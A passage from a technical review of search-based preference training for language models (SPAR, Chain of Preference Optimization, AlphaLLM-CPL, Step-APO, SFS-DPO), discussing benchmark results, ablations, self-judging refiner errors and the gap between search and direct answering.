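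| Model | Original | Initial fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.9 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 74.2 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4 | – | 84.9 | 85.8 | 86.1 |

Every model improved in every round, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended slightly above GPT-4-Turbo's 81.3 percent. Self-Rewarding, an earlier method in which a model judges its own independently sampled answers, brought the same Llama model to 79.3 percent with a similar amount of training data. The two methods differ in both their responses and their judges, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision.

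The ablations are somewhat more informative. On the strictest IFEval measure, where an answer must meet every requirement in the prompt, the full system scored 78.0 percent. Removing refinement lowered the score by 2.6 points, removing tree search by 2.0 and removing iterative training by 0.9. On FollowBench, which includes more subjective requirements, the same removals lowered the score by 3.1, 1.7 and 2.0 points. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score of 78 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the order of these effects is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that removing tree search leaves fewer pairs and drops the prompts that need several revisions. If so, part of the benefit of tree search comes from getting pairs from more prompts, including harder ones.

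### Testing for irrelevant differences

Two small experiments test the main argument for revision, that the responses in a pair should differ only in what matters. In the first, the model has to write a letter a given number of times, such as "a" twelve times. The rejected response has the wrong number of lowercase letters. The preferred response has the right number, in lowercase in one dataset and in capitals in the other. The prompt allows either, so both datasets have correct labels and equally good preferred responses.

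The model made more progress in counting from the lowercase pairs than from the pairs with capitals, from which it quickly learned to write capitals. The DPO gradient suggests this is because the two responses in a lowercase pair are identical until one of them stops, so their shared letters cancel and the update trains the model only on where to stop. In a pair with capitals, the responses differ from the first letter, so the model can lower the loss without learning to count.

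In the second experiment, the model had to begin a story with one given sentence and end it with another. The rejected story lacked one of these sentences. Training improved accuracy when the preferred story had the same plot as the rejected one, but made the model worse when the plots differed.

These results are good evidence that irrelevant differences can be harmful even when the responses and labels are correct. They don't show how much a smaller mismatch helps, since a different plot isn't necessarily less probable under the policy. Irrelevant differences are also smaller in real data than in these experiments. The two responses in a *SPAR* pair had an average string similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for independently sampled responses.

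### When the refiner judges its own revisions

The main weakness of *SPAR* is that the same model writes the revisions and decides which to accept. Cheng and colleagues used 200 held-out failed answers to compare the final refiner's judgments with GPT-4o's. The table gives the percentage of revisions each judge rated correct.

| How the refiner chose a revision | GPT-4o | Final refiner |
|---|---|---|
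| Single revision | 69.5 | 65.0 |
| Best of several revisions | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Repeated revision | 71.0 | 82.0 |
| Breadth-first tree search | 79.0 | 90.5 |

The refiner was stricter than GPT-4o about single revisions. It was also stricter about revisions by GPT-4o-mini, accepting 71.0 percent of them, while GPT-4o accepted 79.0 percent. It overrated revisions only when its own verdicts had helped choose them, so the overrating isn't simply leniency. A search that stops at the first accepted revision finds good revisions, but also bad ones that the judge wrongly accepts.

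This problem is worse on hard prompts. Let p be the probability that a revision is correct, t the probability that the judge accepts a correct revision, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the search draws independent revisions until the judge accepts one, the accepted revision is correct with probability

pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

Suppose 90 percent of correct revisions and 20 percent of incorrect ones are accepted (t = 0.9, f = 0.2). If half of all revisions are correct, 82 percent of the accepted revisions are correct. If only a tenth are correct, that falls to 33 percent. A larger search budget would produce pairs for more of the hard prompts, but the preferred response could therefore be incorrect in most of the extra pairs.

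By GPT-4o's judgment, at least one in eight of the revisions that the final refiner accepted was wrong. Such errors can carry over to the next round. Suppose a prompt asks for a story that ends with "The devil is in the details", and the refiner doesn't notice when the story continues for another sentence. It accepts a revision with this flaw, and DPO trains the actor to prefer it. The refiner then trains on both the revision and its own approval. In the next round, the actor makes the mistake more often, and the refiner judges those answers correct. Because only failed answers are revised, the data may never contain a pair that corrects the mistake.

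Resampling doesn't prevent labeling errors, since the same judge labels the new data. A separate judge would help only if it made different errors. In *SPAR*, IFEval scores rose over three rounds despite these errors. The refiner's accuracy on a difficult judging test also rose, from 65.5 to 68.3 percent, so some of the improvement may come from better labels.

### Which parts of the tree become pairs

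Three other systems from 2024 choose different steps from the search tree. In *Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024), the model generates ten possible next steps at each point, rates them itself and keeps the best five. Each step on a path the search finally selects becomes a preferred response, and each alternative not on a selected path becomes a rejected one. The training doesn't use reference answers.

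*Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaLLM-CPL, which pairs alternative steps whose values differ by more than a set margin and pairs complete solutions by the same rule. *CPL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Step-APO, which searches over the steps of a plan, such as which theorem to apply, before the model writes out the solution. It pairs every plan step that has a positive value with every alternative that has a negative value.

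| System | Preferred step | Rejected step | New search data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Highest value | Lowest value | Each round |
| Chain of Preference Optimization | On a selected path | Any unselected alternative | Only in a side experiment |
| AlphaLLM-CPL | Higher value | Lower by a set margin | None |
| Step-APO | Positive value | Negative value | One second round |

*Chain of Preference Optimization* provides the clearest evidence that rejected steps are useful. Zhang and colleagues compared its preference training with supervised fine-tuning on the selected paths from the same kind of search. Average accuracy across seven datasets rose from 38.3 percent with fine-tuning to 40.9 percent with preference training for Llama 2 7B, from 43.1 to 45.2 for Llama 2 13B, and from 45.8 to 49.1 for Mistral 7B. Preference training added information about which steps the search had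 rejected, but both methods learned from the same kind of preferred text, so neither better preferred responses nor a smaller mismatch can explain the gain.

The choice of which unselected steps to reject mattered less. With the same number of pairs, results were similar whether the rejected steps were only the lowest-rated alternatives, all alternatives rated below the preferred step, or all unselected steps. Under the last rule, a preferred step can have a lower rating than a rejected one, because the label depends on whether the step led to a path that the search later selected.

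The evidence for comparing steps instead of whole solutions is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on pairs of complete paths gave 4.6 percent lower accuracy, in relative terms, than training on step pairs on Bamboogle, a small set of questions that require several facts. It also did worse than supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to the openings that paths from the same tree share, which made up 28 percent of the text and contribute nothing to the DPO gradient. Step pairs also compare the steps within those openings with alternatives. In Step-APO's experiments there was almost no difference, with ordinary DPO reaching 37.7 percent on MATH with whole responses and 37.9 percent with steps.

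In AlphaLLM-CPL, Mistral 7B reached 52.3 percent accuracy on GSM8K when trained on complete solutions alone, and 54.8 percent when trained on complete solutions and steps together. But the combined dataset was also 80 percent larger. Xie and colleagues' rule, which takes only the best and worst steps, gave 53.9 percent on the same test.

More pairs from the same tree don't always help. For Step-APO, using all qualifying pairs of plan steps worked better than using one pair per branch point, but using all qualifying pairs of final solutions lowered accuracy. Using every pair gives more influence to prefixes with many continuations, as the theory of tree samples predicts. The drop may also come from training too much on final solutions, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret it.

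### Using the size of the value gap

Step-APO also changes the loss. If V⁺ and V⁻ are the searched values of the states after the preferred and rejected steps, and m is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, it minimizes

−log σ( βm − (V⁺ − V⁻) )

Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same influence at the start of a round, but here a pair with a larger value gap has more. A typical gap of 0.7 raises the initial weight from 0.50 to 0.67. With β = 0.1, it also increases the m needed to reach the same loss by 7, which corresponds to another factor of 1,100 in the ratio of the two steps' probabilities.

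Wang and colleagues tested Step-APO on DeepSeekMath-7B with first-round search data. Accuracy on MATH was 36.3 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 37.9 percent after step-level DPO and 40.6 percent after Step-APO. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark not used in training, the corresponding scores were 42.7, 42.7 and 48.8 percent. The preference methods used the same search output, so Step-APO's advantage over step-level DPO is evidence of better use of the labels, not of better responses or a smaller mismatch. But Step-APO also pushes harder on the average pair, which could explain some of the gain. Giving every pair the same offset, equal to the average gap, would test whether the individual values matter.

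AlphaLLM-CPL instead uses the reward gap between the two responses to help decide the order of the training pairs. It combines the gap with the log-ratio of the responses' probabilities under the current policy, and starts with pairs that have a large gap and a preferred response that is already relatively likely. After two passes over the data, Mistral 7B scored 57.3 percent on GSM8K with this order, compared with 53.6 percent when the same responses and labels were used in random order. Both figures are for the best saved checkpoint, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

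This gain is only weak evidence that a policy learns best from responses it could already produce, because in the ablation, ordering by reward alone worked better than ordering by the policy's probabilities alone. Combining the two worked best when reward had the larger weight. The experiment does show that old search data can still be useful, since AlphaLLM-CPL improved during its second pass without running any new searches.

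### Later systems

Among the later systems described above, *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization* still trains by DPO on new tree searches. DeepSearch and OPTS-TTPO use reinforcement learning, and SDPO uses self-distillation. These examples suggest that developers now have more ways to learn from search without treating its output as a direct answer, but they don't show how common each approach is.

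*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to correct earlier mistakes. Its method, SFS-DPO, first trains on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect steps, then on pairs whose prefix contains an incorrect step. In these later pairs, the preferred continuation points out the error and gives the correct step, while the rejected one continues the faulty solution. Pairs that follow only successful search paths don't include such prefixes.

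The second stage uses 8,416 pairs, built without tree search from an existing dataset. Seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were trained on the same pairs. The full method raised average accuracy by 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. Most of the MATH gain came from the first stage, which alone added 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. On university science problems outside the training data, the full method gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the first stage alone. Learning to recover may therefore help more on unfamiliar problems, although the test has only 272 questions.

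All seven models trained on the same wrong steps, so most of them were trained to correct mistakes they hadn't made. DAgger would instead use each model's own mistakes. Training one Qwen2 model on the correction pairs alone, without the first stage, lowered its MATH accuracy from 53.9 percent to 53.1 percent, while using both stages raised it to 55.6 percent.

### What resampling changes

Resampling makes the data current, but search still differs from direct answering. The table shows this difference in Xie and colleagues' results by comparing the trained policy's accuracy without search to the share of questions for which search finds a correct answer.

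| Test | Before, direct | Before, search | After, direct | After, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 60.6 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 92.1 |
| AI2Science, middle school | 70.9 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 97.3 |
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 90.2 |

The accuracy gap between the trained policy's direct answers and its search narrowed from 22.4 to 15.7 points on ARC-C and from 19.6 to 9.1 on AI2Science, but hardly changed on GSM8K. The policy therefore still answers differently from its own search, and some of the narrowing may simply reflect the limit of 100 percent. The search also checks candidate answers against the correct one, which the policy can't do when it answers directly, and new samples don't remove that advantage. A gap also remains in *SPAR*, where tree search during use raised the trained Llama model's IFEval score from 81.8 to 83.7 percent.

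Resampling can help even when it doesn't make the data more on-policy, because a better policy improves the search. In Step-APO's second round, Wang and colleagues ran new searches with the improved policy but trained the original base model on the results. The new data were probably more off-policy for that model than the first round's, yet accuracy rose from 40.6 to 41.6 percent on MATH and from 71.1 to 73.8 percent on GSM8K. The second round also had three times as many questions and a better value model. The gain can't have come from more on-policy data, so it must have come from better responses, better labels or more data.

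Once the gap between search and direct answering closes, further rounds of training may help little. Zhang and colleagues repeated their method on Bamboogle with new data each round. Direct accuracy rose from 29.6 to 32.0 and then 33.6 percent, matching the tree search, but fell to 31.2 percent after the next round. They suspect that training had made the model's responses less varied, leaving the search fewer alternatives to explore. The drop is only three of the 125 questions, so it is weak evidence that the extra round did harm.
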